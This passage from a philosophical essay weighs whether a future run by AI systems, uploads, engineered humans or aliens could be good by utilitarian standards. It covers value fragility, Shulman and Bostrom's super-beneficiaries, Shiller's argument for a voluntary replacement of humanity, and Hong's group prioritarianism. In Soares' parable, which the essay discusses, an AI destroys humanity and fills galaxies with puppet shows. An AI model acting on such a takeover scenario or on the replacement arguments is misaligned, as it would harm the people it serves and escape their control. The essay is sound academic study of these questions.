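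However, these futures are not all bad by the utilitarian standard. A hedonist should consider endless repetition of the best possible experience an excellent outcome, as long as somebody is having it each time. She should also accept false feelings of discovery if they are as pleasant as real ones, just as she accepts the deceived farmer's contentment. Only the future with no experiences would be worthless to her. On an objective list theory that includes knowledge and friendship, the false discoveries would be a serious loss too. Yudkowsky's examples mainly show how easily a future could go wrong by the standard of richer human values, and a utilitarian can accept most of them without worrying about total welfare.

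Carlsmith discusses the wider claim in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He notes an objection from Katja Grace, who also studies AI risk, that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being slightly different. Removing boredom altogether is a much bigger change than making it a little weaker. A more general case for fragility relies on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people try hard to raise it. Two sets of values may lead to the same choice in every ordinary situation anyone has faced, but to completely different futures if someone with the power to rearrange galaxies acted on them. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track for a while, so at first it doesn't matter which train you take, but they end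 in different cities.

Carlsmith's main complaint is that this argument is too broad, because it applies to any two sets of values that differ, and so to any two people. A classical utilitarian and a *negative utilitarian*, who cares only about reducing suffering, may give to the same charities today. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's own friends think that endless repetition or a life of pleasant illusions would be fine. By Yudkowsky's standard, giving them the future would be about as bad as giving it to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Carlsmith's own values could also change slightly if he read a book or fell in love, and by the same standard he then couldn't trust himself with the future either.

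One way to avoid this is to say that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still expects that many people would do far better than a paperclip machine. But if small differences between humans turn out to be harmless, that is some evidence that small differences between humans and newcomers would be harmless too.

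Barnett made a similar point to Shah. If utilitarian values are so fragile that almost any large change would destroy them, there is little reason to expect future humans to keep them. If they are robust enough to survive many human generations, they might survive other changes too.

### Who will welcome the strangers?

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Nate Soares argues that we can't count on newcomers to be kind to everyone just because kindness to everyone is not a specifically human ideal. He shares the wish for a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves, but he argues that this is a wish humans have, and that other minds won't have it unless something gives it to them.

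In one of his parables, humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who would like to kill the humans and use their resources. The humans learn that the queen is sentient and ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another. "That's a you thing," the drones reply. Even if humans wish the queen well, that gives her no reason to care about them.

Soares is right that an ideal can include everyone without everyone accepting it. The utilitarian standard gives the queen's welfare full weight without making her a utilitarian. But this doesn't show that concern for others is rare among minds, and Soares acknowledges that he is stating his position rather than arguing for it at length. Barnett suggests that many conscious minds would find the goal of good experiences simple and natural, which is compatible with everything the drones say.

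The parable also doesn't show that the queen's future would be worthless. She is sentient, so if she enjoys her conquests, her enjoyment counts. A galaxy of happy ant queens might contain a great deal of by-product welfare, though a utilitarian would have to subtract the misery and lost lives of everyone they killed.

Soares's other parable removes that possibility. An AI destroys humanity and all the aliens it can reach, then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets' speeches are complex and no two are alike, but neither the puppets nor the AI feels anything, and nobody is watching. Here *d* is zero, and so is the value of the whole future unless somebody still tries to create welfare. With *D* at only 10, the human future from the table is worth 1.009 and the redrawn one 0.00001. A utilitarian therefore has much more reason to worry about whether newcomers have experiences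 than about whether they hold utilitarian beliefs.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds don't value variety or the welfare of others. They argue that if one of these minds gained enough power, it would leave no room for anyone else's way of life. They would still be happy to see some such minds in a diverse civilisation one day, as long as none of them could kill its neighbours.

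They also say that they would find it dystopian to lock civilisation into the values of the twenty-first century. This is consistent with the claim that value is fragile. *Value is Fragile* calls for successors to inherit "metamorals" as well as morals, meaning the standards people use to decide that an old value was mistaken. People stopped approving of slavery by applying other values they held. If successors kept those standards, they could drop many present values and still improve on them. On this view, losing our way of correcting values is a much greater danger than losing any particular value.

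Even a weaker inheritance of human values might prevent the worst outcomes. According to the online post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs may well be at least a little kind to humans, as humans are to animals. The post describes his dispute with Soares and Yudkowsky as unresolved. Even if Christiano is right, a little kindness might lead AIs to spare the existing farmers but not to create new happy beings, so it would make more difference to the farmers than to total wellbeing.

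### What each side needs to be true

Shah and Barnett held fairly similar views on whether alignment work is bad by the utilitarian standard. Barnett put the chance that it is at more than 30%, perhaps more than 40%, and Shah agreed that it was plausibly bad. Shah objected more to Barnett's use of the argument to cast doubt on slowing down AI, though Barnett said his view on that also rested on how delay would harm people alive now.

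Shah's argument requires concern for everyone's welfare to be less common among newcomers than among humans. To test this directly, we would need minds that have moral views and developed independently of ours, but we have none to study. Studying octopuses may help us understand which beings can feel pain, but it wouldn't show us which ones would become utilitarians. If separate human cultures had each arrived at impartial concern independently, that would suggest the idea isn't an accident of one history. But because those cultures were all human, we couldn't tell whether they arrived at the idea because it is simple or because humans feel empathy.

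AI systems are an imperfect test too. Barnett guessed in the 2024 exchange that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person. But a system trained on human writing can repeat what utilitarians have written, just as Ruth can say that animals matter. A more informative test would be whether a system helps others when that means giving up something else it is pursuing. Researchers could also train a system on text with the moral philosophy removed and see whether it still showed impartial concern.

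Barnett's position needs less support, because he claims only that there is no strong reason to expect humans to do better. It would be hard to defend if newcomers had no welfare, or if deliberate effort were vastly more productive and newcomers were much less inclined to make it.

Greenblatt's argument requires a high value of *D* and a minority of humans who want to create welfare and roughly agree on what it is. He expects thoughtful humans to converge on views close to his own, and expects AIs to agree with him less. The moral philosophers in Kahane and colleagues' study didn't settle on one view of utilitarianism, which is some reason to doubt that humans would converge. But they had thought about ethics for only a few years or decades, and Greenblatt has in mind much longer reflection with help from much smarter advisers.

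Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on small differences in values being disastrous between humans and newcomers but tolerable between humans. One test would be to ask people who agree about everyday moral questions what they would do, in detail, with almost unlimited resources. If their answers differed wildly and each was appalled by the others' plans, keeping the future in human hands would protect much less of what any one of them values than it seems to.

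## Genetic engineering, uploading and non-human newcomers under each standard

Barnett's three examples were genetic engineering, uploading and the arrival of conscious aliens. Shah thought the first two were broadly fine because he expected people's values to stay close to his own. But any of the three could go well or badly, and the facts that matter differ from case to case.

### Choosing a child

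Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) must often choose which of several embryos to implant. Laboratories can help them compare embryos with *polygenic scores*, which use thousands of DNA variants to estimate traits such as a child's height or risk of heart disease. *Editing* changes an embryo's DNA. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three start-ups were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. One has since closed, and a co-founder has started another company with a similar aim.

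In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of *procreative beneficence*, which holds that parents who can choose among possible children should use the information they have to pick one whose life they expect to go at least as well as any of the others'. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu confuses reasons with obligations. Parents plausibly have some reason to want the best for their children, but much less plausibly does a mother do wrong by implanting an embryo with slightly poorer prospects than another. Savulescu and Guy Kahane later described the principle as "a significant moral reason" to choose the best child, although they still used the word "obligation" in their paper's title.

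Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence is narrower than the utilitarian standard because it considers only the chosen child's own welfare. Suppose a couple expects one embryo to become a contented recluse with a welfare of 70, and another to become a nurse with a welfare of 65 whose work adds 20 to her patients' lives. Savulescu's principle favours the recluse, but a utilitarian prefers the nurse because her total is 85. On the total view, two children with a welfare of 50 each would be better still, at 100, but procreative beneficence doesn't cover how many children to have. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* extends the principle from embryos to artificial successors, which turns it into an argument for replacing humanity.

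Some traits help a child only by putting others at a disadvantage. If employers prefer tall men, a boy who gains from being tall may cause a shorter rival to lose just as much. If every couple selects for height, the boys rank the same as before and their parents have paid for the tests. Intelligence might work like this too, or cleverer people might cure diseases and make everyone better off. Learning which effect is larger could change a utilitarian's mind about selecting for intelligence. She would also want to know how well the tests work. La Nueva España's *¿Elegir embriones por su inteligencia?* (2026) points out that a polygenic score can't predict a particular child's intelligence, which also depends on factors such as family, schooling and nutrition.

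If we count only people who will exist whatever anyone decides, we judge embryo selection and embryo editing differently. Editing an embryo that a couple would have implanted anyway benefits the child. If the couple implants a different embryo instead, they have a different child. She isn't better off than she would otherwise have been, because she would not otherwise have existed, so only the effects on her parents and other existing people count.

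### What people say about embryos, and what they choose

Americans' opinions about gene editing depend heavily on its purpose. Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (2018) reports a survey of 2,537 adults, 72% of whom thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. Only 19% thought it appropriate to make a baby more intelligent. But 65% also said that testing gene editing on human embryos would take technology too far. Many respondents must therefore have approved of the treatment but objected to tests that experts expect it to require.

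People make a similar distinction about selecting embryos. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review, cites a survey in which 72–77% of Americans approved of selecting for health conditions but only 30–36% approved of selecting for other traits. In another survey, 38% said they would more likely than not use a free, safe test for educational attainment if they were already having IVF. The reviewers warn that such answers may be first impressions. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) found that people who saw a list of concerns at the start of a survey were less likely to approve of screening and more likely to be unsure, but only slightly more likely to disapprove.

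In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 1,467 American and 623 Chinese adults to choose between two hypothetical embryos. According to La Nueva España, 61.4% of the Americans would test for the risk of low cognitive ability and antisocial behaviour, and 66.7% would test for heart disease and visual impairment. Americans were 34.1 percentage points less likely to choose an embryo with a well above average risk of either non-medical trait than one with an average risk. In China the drop was 41.1 points. Dolan (2026) notes in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* that people favour screening for disease over screening for intelligence when asked in the abstract, but that the difference nearly disappeared when they had to pick an embryo.

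These participants' choices may not match their general opinions about enhancement, just as Ruth's shopping didn't match what she said about pigs. The study doesn't show that Americans have become more accepting of enhancement since 2018, because Pew asked about making a baby more intelligent, whereas Awad and colleagues asked people to weigh a risk of low ability. A mother can want to spare her child a difficulty without wanting the child to be exceptionally intelligent. The participants also had to choose one embryo, even if they disliked the idea of choosing.

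Opinion may be very different elsewhere. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* surveyed Muslim undergraduates and found that about 55% opposed polygenic screening and 20.5% supported it. One student said that Allah had made everyone for a reason, so people shouldn't screen embryos to improve their own future, an objection that would apply even if the test were more accurate.

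### Enhancement beyond human limits

None of these surveys asked about anything very drastic. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects *radical enhancement*, which *Thoughts about our species' future* (Agar, 2010) defines as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans.

Agar's case rests on *species-relativism*, the idea that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post about his book *Humanity's End*, sets out the argument in steps. People should promote what they value. Radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human and whose way of life has no value for humans, so people shouldn't pursue it.

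Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, lists art, relationships and even morality among the goods that Agar thinks are at risk. Optimists expect enhanced people to keep enjoying chess and quantum physics. Bronstein shares Agar's doubts, noting that few humans share chimpanzees' enjoyment of picking lice out of each other's hair.

Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, considers a player with a chess computer in her brain. She could beat any champion, but she would miss the experience of developing her talent over many years. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), another blog post, discusses two ways of valuing enhancement. On an objective ideal, a bigger improvement in ability is better, which favours the implant. On an anthropocentric ideal, an improvement's value depends on human standards, which may favour the years of practice. A utilitarian can agree with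 Agar about what humans value and still ask how well the player's life goes. If she found new games just as absorbing, total wellbeing would not fall.

Agar relies on a precautionary principle that requires supporters of radical enhancement to show that they can avoid the worst outcomes. He needs this principle because, even if he shows that human goods *might* disappear, the benefits could still outweigh the losses. But as the philosopher Neil Manson has pointed out, such a principle is only a template until someone specifies which harms count, how strong the evidence for them must be and what to do about them. Depending on those choices, it could also count against staying as we are, since unenhanced humans might fail to stop a plague that enhanced ones would have stopped.

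Agar denies that his position is like racism. He says that racists harm people who exist, while someone who prefers that enhanced beings never come into existence has "mere existential prejudice" against beings who are so far theoretical. This reply is good on a person-affecting view but poor on the total view, on which the happy lives that never begin are a loss.

He also argues that enhanced people might treat the rest of humanity roughly as humans treat other animals. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, gives medical experiments as an example. Bronstein adds that many of the world's poor can't get treatment for malaria, so they would have no choice about whether to join the enhanced. If this happened, existing people would lose a great deal, and total wellbeing could fall too, which should worry a utilitarian.

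Brennan nevertheless thinks people could reach radical enhancement safely by many moderate steps. Each generation would raise its abilities a little above what had become normal. Children would receive some of the enhancements before birth or in their earliest years, so no adult would have to change so much that her old life meant nothing to her.

This plan protects individuals better than it protects present values. Each generation might be content with the next, yet the tenth might care about nothing that the first cared about. Agar thinks people should judge enhancement by the values they have now rather than those they might acquire, but some people may not mind if their values change slowly. If people today would, on reflection, accept how each change came about, the loss of their present tastes would be a much weaker objection.

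### A million copies of a mind

*Uploading* means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a copy of her mind on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson tried to predict the consequences in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for "emulation"). He assumes that ems can do nearly all jobs and that copying them is cheap. Employers make huge numbers of copies of the most productive ems, until competition drives wages down close to the cost of keeping an em running. Most ems work most of the time. Ordinary humans can't compete with them and have to live on whatever investments they own.

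Hanson wrote the book mainly to forecast this world, not to recommend it, but his assessment is fairly favourable. Ems don't have to go hungry or fall ill, even on subsistence wages, and he expects most of them to find their lives worth living. Because there would be so many of them, someone who adds up welfare could think this a very good world, even if many people alive today would hate it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also think wages could fall too low to support a human. They worry about early death as well, because a company could delete an outdated digital mind and immediately replace it with a newer one. A digital economy might therefore contain vast numbers of minds that live only briefly.

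Suppose a million ems with a welfare of 1 each replace a thousand people with a welfare of 60 each. Total welfare rises from 60,000 to 1,000,000. But if the ems' lives are slightly bad, at −1 each, the total falls to −1,000,000. A small mistake about the quality of an em's life can therefore change the total by more than the combined welfare of the original thousand people. The ems may also feel nothing, which would make their total zero. If each em would have a welfare of 1 if conscious, the replacement raises expected total welfare as long as the chance that the ems are conscious is above 6%.

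Ems might also run thousands of times faster than brains, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that we should then measure the length of a life in subjective time. They cite Hanson's estimate that running an em twice as fast would take about twice as much hardware. So the same hardware might give one em a thousand years of experience in a calendar year, or a thousand ems a year each. These could be equally good on the total view. If only existing people count, speeding up an existing person benefits her, but creating 999 others does not count as a benefit unless they are somehow her as well.

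In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed whether an upload is the same person as the original. Suppose a machine scans Ruth's brain without harming her and starts running the upload. Ruth is still sitting in her chair, so the upload seems to be someone else. The upload would have been exactly the same if the scan had destroyed her brain, so it seems it would still have been someone else and Ruth would be dead. But suppose surgeons instead replace 1% of her original brain with circuits every month. It is hard to pick a month in which she dies, so she seems to be alive after a hundred months, when none of that brain is left.

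Chalmers was more hopeful about gradual replacement than about a sudden switch. He also used gradual replacement to argue that an upload could be conscious. If Ruth's experiences faded as the circuits took over, she would still say that everything looked as vivid as ever, and she would be badly wrong about her own mind. Chalmers found that implausible. This argument makes conscious uploads more credible, but someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can accept that Ruth would be wrong in this way.

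The total view doesn't require an answer about identity, because a good year of life adds the same amount whether Ruth or someone exactly like her lives it. On a critical-level view, the number of lives also matters. With a critical level of 20, an em that lives for one year and has a lifetime welfare of 25 improves the outcome by 5. Suppose an employer instead runs a separate one-day copy for each day of that year. If the copies are 365 different beings, their welfare still totals 25, but each falls far short of the critical level, and together they make the outcome worse by 7,275.

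Ruth needs to know whether the upload would be her, because she wants to live and see her children grow up. If it isn't her, a stranger with her memories will believe that her children are its own. If somebody makes ten thousand copies, all of them will believe it. Even if ems had nearly the same values as living people, as Shah expected, uploading could still kill everyone who tried it.

### Sharing with aliens

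The aliens in Barnett's example have human-level minds and want to settle on Earth. How bad this would be by the values people hold depends mostly on what humans would have to give up. People might keep nearly everything they care about if the settlers farmed a desert and traded fairly, but not if the settlers outvoted them. The rescue studies suggest that most people would side with humans in a conflict. Whether this is a prejudice is a separate question, which the philosopher Bernard Williams explored by imagining an alien invasion.

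For a utilitarian, whether the aliens' move is good depends on how they would have lived otherwise, as with the valley's newcomers. If their planet was dying, the move could save billions of lives, but if they were already happy at home, the humans' losses could easily be greater than the aliens' gains.

Sharing becomes harder when newcomers benefit far more than humans do from the same resources. In 1974, Robert Nozick used such a being to argue against utilitarianism. Suppose each of a hundred sacks of grain would add 1 unit to a villager's welfare but 10 units to that of a *utility monster*, which never gets full. Giving the monster all the grain produces 1,000 units of welfare instead of 100, so a utilitarian should do it even if the villagers starve. Nozick found this unacceptable. Derek Parfit thought it was hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one. But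 it isn't hard to imagine a population millions of times larger, whose combined welfare can outweigh the villagers' just as easily.

### Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom think digital minds might really turn out like this. They find "monster" insulting and call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare a *super-beneficiary*. (A *super-patient* would be a being whose interests count for more because its moral status is higher than a human's, a possibility they consider more controversial.)

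"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes several ways to make a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Digital minds could need fewer resources, since they don't need food or housing. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten of them for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds could also be happier than humans. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designers could build minds without this imbalance.

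Designers could also make minds that have high welfare on other theories, such as minds that want only very easy things, like there being at least fourteen stars, or minds with more knowledge and deeper friendships than any human. Some philosophers don't count unreasonable desires, so on their view a mind that cared only about stars might gain nothing from getting what it wants. But Shulman and Bostrom think that, on most popular theories, some kind of digital mind would get far more welfare than a human from the same resources.

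*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates one being who outweighs a human with many beings who do so collectively. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, but its first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds can multiply quickly. The objection is fair, and it matters to anyone who would let many beings together outweigh a human but would not let a single being do so. It makes less difference on the total view, because one kilowatt can still produce more welfare in many small lives than in one human life.

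People could decide not to create super-beneficiaries. On the total view, this might lose most of the value the future could have had. Agar thinks humans have good reason to refuse, because such beings would have stronger claims on scarce resources than humans have. Someone who counts only existing people would agree. But once super-beneficiaries exist, their welfare counts on her view too. If she adds up benefits, she should then want them to have nearly everything, even though she should have opposed creating them.

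Digital minds could reproduce so fast that they would pose a problem even for people who reject utilitarianism. If every mind received an equal basic income, each share would soon be too small to feed a human. If every mind had a vote, humans would lose control of taxes and property. Shulman and Bostrom compare such fast reproduction to a machine that could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. People would surely limit the machine's use, so similar limits on digital minds need not reflect prejudice.

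### A ten-thousandth of everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B on the total view. Ordinary humans, they suggest, might find C at least 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

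By the utilitarian standard, if welfare rises in proportion to the resources that super-beneficiaries receive, giving up a ten-thousandth of those resources reduces welfare by about a ten-thousandth.

The humans' figure depends on how much people still gain from money once they are immensely rich. If benefit grows with the logarithm of wealth, as in the survey about dividing $1,000, every tenfold increase in wealth is equally valuable. Policy C gives humans a ten-thousandth of what they would have under A, so they lose four of these increases. They would keep 90% of the benefit only if A gave them forty such increases, making them 10⁴⁰ times as rich as someone whose life is barely worth living.

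Reaching 90% is much easier if people eventually run out of things to want. If the economy grew to a trillion times its present size, humans under C would be a hundred million times as rich as they are today, and it is hard to think what a family would do with more.

But people also want some things that money can't buy. A woman who wants humans to keep governing the Earth might rank C far below A, however rich C made her.

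Shulman and Bostrom think C would be harder to maintain than to describe, since humans would be a tiny, slow-witted minority. They suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They also ask whether it is wrong to design someone's wishes to ensure her consent, and note that people would be uneasy about parents who edited their children's genes for the same purpose.

### The verdicts compared

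In the table below, a verdict is *clear* if it follows from the description of the case, *conditional* if it depends on the fact named, and *unknown* if it depends on a question nobody yet knows how to settle. Genetic engineering and newcomers each have two rows because their milder and more extreme versions get different verdicts.

| Change | Held values | Total view | Existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|
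| Safe gene editing to treat serious disease | Conditional: most Americans like the aim, but most object to embryo tests | Clear gain | Clear gain, if the same child would exist anyway |
| Radical genetic enhancement | Conditional: a loss if it destroys goods that people want to last | Conditional: a gain if enhanced lives go better and others don't pay too much for it | Conditional: a loss if enhanced people mistreat the rest |
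| Uploading, in a world like Hanson's | Unknown: is the upload the same person? | Conditional: a gain if ems are conscious and their lives are worth living | Unknown: is the upload the same person? |
| Aliens settle on Earth | Conditional: how much must humans give up? | Conditional: a gain if the aliens gain more than humans lose | Conditional: much the same, since the aliens already exist |
| People create super-beneficiaries and give them everything | Clear loss | Clear gain | Clear loss |

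## The argument for replacing humanity with happier beings

If super-beneficiaries received all the world's resources, people would have no resources to raise children, and humanity would end when those now alive died. In 2017, Shiller argued that humanity should aim for a similar ending, brought about slowly and without hurting anybody. Judgments based on human values and on the impartial utilitarian standard differ more over replacement than over any other change, because replacement could raise total welfare enormously but would leave nobody who holds today's values and remove the families, nations and species that many of those values are about.

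### Shiller's argument

Shiller makes two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness. He defends this only briefly, pointing out that engineers can already copy some of what neurons do. If neurons control all our actions, enough artificial ones in the right arrangement should produce a creature that acts as we do. He admits that people can still debate whether it would feel anything.

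He also assumes that the builders could leave out humanity's faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. The builders would have no reason to copy joints that ache with age, longing for things one can't have, or cruelty to others.

The moral premise is the *Future Beneficence Principle*, that people should greatly improve the welfare of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller supports it with a more familiar principle, that people shouldn't make themselves better off if future generations would lose far more, again even if this changes who will exist. Anyone who thinks it wrong to keep heating the planet for profit probably accepts this second principle, although many people in the hotter world would never have been born in the cooler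 one.

Shiller argues that it is hard to accept a duty not to harm future people while rejecting a duty to benefit them. One defence of this position is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Shiller finds that distinction suspect and thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it, which is irrelevant here because neither duty concerns intentions. Another defence is that lowering people's welfare is worse than failing to raise it. But if each policy leads to different people existing, no policy raises or lowers anyone's welfare. A duty not to lower future welfare can then only mean a duty not to choose the future with less of it, which is also a duty to choose the future with more. Shiller adds that most large policies both benefit and harm later people, so someone who counted only the harm would have to reject nearly all of them.

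In a footnote, Shiller considers the idea that history has a course of its own, which people must not make worse but needn't improve. He replies that any such course is hard to identify when the future depends so heavily on what people choose. This leaves a gap in his argument, because someone could hold instead that a generation must leave the world no worse than it found it and owes its successors nothing more. That view would explain what is wrong with heating the planet, and it wouldn't require anyone to build a utopia.

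Human lives fall well below the best possible lives, and designed beings could come much closer while using land, energy and materials more efficiently. If the principle holds, Shiller concludes, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" once they can build such beings, and give the resources to their artificial successors. The reason to do this is stronger than the reason to choose the best child, because every later generation would benefit. He thinks it about as plausible that people should replace all other animals too, because so many wild animals lead desperate lives.

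### A voluntary ending

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". One generation could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He does not propose forcing this on living people, or that anyone commit suicide. He leaves open whether people would be wrong to refuse, and he allows that couples may have a right to decide what kind of children to have.

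A species doesn't make decisions, however. As long as nobody was forced to stop, humanity could survive if one couple in a hundred had biological children who wanted to do the same. But each couple might instead choose an artificial child because it would be happier, while hoping that other couples would carry on the human line. Humanity would then die out although nearly everyone would have voted against it, much as Ruth bought cheap bacon but might have voted for a law against the crates.

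The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if living people would have to sacrifice comparatively little, so Shiller's argument requires that the last humans live comfortably. He says they needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial children. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives reasons to doubt that they would be comfortable. Knowing that humanity is about to end could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people couldn't console one another with the thought that the world would go on. Torres cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks many people would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. Artificial children might lessen that loss. For example, a cancer researcher would mind humanity's end less if somebody were going to finish her work and still had a use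 for it.

But discomfort is only part of the harm to living people. On a preference view of welfare, a man who wanted human grandchildren is worse off without them even if he dies content. The more living people want humanity to last, the more its ending harms them. A utilitarian can reply that their loss is still tiny beside the welfare of all later generations. Shiller's principle is more modest than the utilitarian's. It requires sacrifices only when they are comparatively small, so it gives living people more grounds to refuse.

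### Shiller's replies to three objections

Some people think that hardship gives human lives their depth, and that nothing is an achievement unless one might have failed. Shiller agrees that some obstacles make a life better, but doubts that humans happen to have the ideal number. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some flaws are valuable, designers could include those and leave out the rest. They could even make beings who look for love and mostly fail to find it because of their own insecurities.

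A more practical objection is that people could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair human bodies, which evolution didn't make easy to fix. He may be wrong if medicine advances far enough, but he also argues that even a perfected human would need food and space, and the same resources might support many artificial lives.

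The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that much of nature would recover if humans withdrew. He also questions whether it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He adds that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. Keeping them would avoid literal extinction, but it would hardly satisfy people who want their own descendants and countries to flourish.

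Shiller accepts that readers may find his conclusion so implausible that they reject one of the argument's assumptions instead. They could deny that people can make artificial minds, or that anyone could ever know they had succeeded. He calls this reasonable but precarious, because better science might remove the doubt without settling the moral question. They could claim that something in humans is irreplaceable. Naturalness is the obvious candidate, since no designed being can have it, but Shiller thinks it ad hoc to make naturalness so important. Or they could hold that we owe future generations very little, which he considers extreme. A less extreme way to avoid the conclusion is to hold that each generation need only leave the world no worse than it found it.

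### A hundred swaps

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) wants humans to survive, but he first shows how hard this is to defend for anyone who judges outcomes only by welfare. He assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's welfare. Under his principle of *beneficent replacement*, replacing any happy human with ten such beings makes a population better.

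The argument starts with a population of a hundred humans. Each of a hundred swaps then produces a better population than the one before. If C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A. So the final population, with a thousand super-beneficiaries and no humans, is the best of them all. Nobody needs to die at any step, because the populations are alternative futures in which different beings live.

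In the table, each human has a welfare of 60 and each super-beneficiary 6,000. A *prioritarian* gives more weight to benefits for those who are worse off. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare, so that each extra unit matters less the more a being already has.

| View | 100 humans | After one swap | After 100 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,000 | 65,940 | 6,000,000 |
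| Average | 60 | about 605 | 6,000 |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | about 775 | about 1,541 | about 77,460 |
| Critical level of 45 | 1,500 | 61,035 | 5,955,000 |

Prioritarians would approve of the swaps even though the humans are much worse off. A swap creates ten well-off beings in place of one poorer one, rather than taking from a poor being to give to a rich one. Even a prioritarian who gave no weight to welfare above the best human level would approve, because ten beings at that level add more than one does. With these numbers, a critical-level view rejects the swaps only if its critical level is above 6,660. Every human life would then make the world worse, so extinction would be better on that view anyway.

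A strict person-affecting view blocks the chain, because a swap makes no particular being better off. But on this view, the populations before and after a swap can't be equally good. If they were, making one super-beneficiary in the later population happier still would make that population better than the earlier one, although nobody who could have lived in the earlier one would have gained. So the two must be unranked, and the view gives no reason to prefer the humans either.

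The person-affecting view also struggles with an example from Derek Parfit, in which people who use up the environment change who is born later. In Hong's version, using up the environment raises the present generation's welfare from 100 to 110. The next generation has a welfare of 50, but if the environment had been preserved, a different generation would have been born with a welfare of 100. On a strict person-affecting view, this harms nobody. A weaker version, which also gives some weight to total or average welfare, can condemn it, but can approve of replacing humanity with happier beings for the same reason.

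### Giving priority to groups

Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off groups as well as worse-off individuals. In his supporting example, people can either build a shopping centre that adds 1 unit a year to the welfare of each of a thousand humans, or keep a reserve where the last hundred polar bears live at 5 units a year each. The humans would gain 1,000 units and the bears would lose only 500, but many people would save the bears. Hong suggests that this is because welfare matters more when it goes to a group that has little of it, whereas the usual explanation is that species matter for their own sake.

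On his *group prioritarianism*, the value of a world with humans and super-beneficiaries is

value = *g*(*S*) + *g*(*H*)

where *S* and *H* are the total welfare of each group and *g* is a curve that flattens as welfare rises. Let *x* be the humans' share of resources, and suppose that super-beneficiaries get *k* times as much welfare from each unit. If *g* is the square root, the value is proportional to √(*k*(1 − *x*)) + √*x*, which is highest when *x* = 1/(1 + *k*). For Hong's *k* of 1,000, humans should get about 0.1% and super-beneficiaries 99.9%. For a *k* of 10,000, humans should get about 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. If *g* is the logarithm, *k* makes no difference and each group gets half.

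With the logarithm, the chain of a hundred swaps should stop after fifty. With the square root, even the last swap is an improvement, because the humans' best share would support only a tenth of a person. The square root saves some humans only if the population is larger. If the chain began with a hundred thousand humans, the swaps should stop when about a hundred were left. The choice of curve therefore matters a great deal, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. The logarithm gives humans half, which would sacrifice almost half of the total welfare the world could contain. The square root sacrifices very little, but it protects humans less as super-beneficiaries improve. At a *k* of one million, humans would get about a millionth.

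The theory also depends on what counts as a group. If every being is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If all beings form a single group, it can become the total view. Both views allow replacement. Hong suggests that a group matters when belonging to it helps to explain large differences in welfare, as being human would in this case. He has no full theory of groups and thinks people must decide which ones matter partly by asking which distributions seem right. Philosophers often work this way, but this method won't persuade anyone who doubts that humans should get a share.

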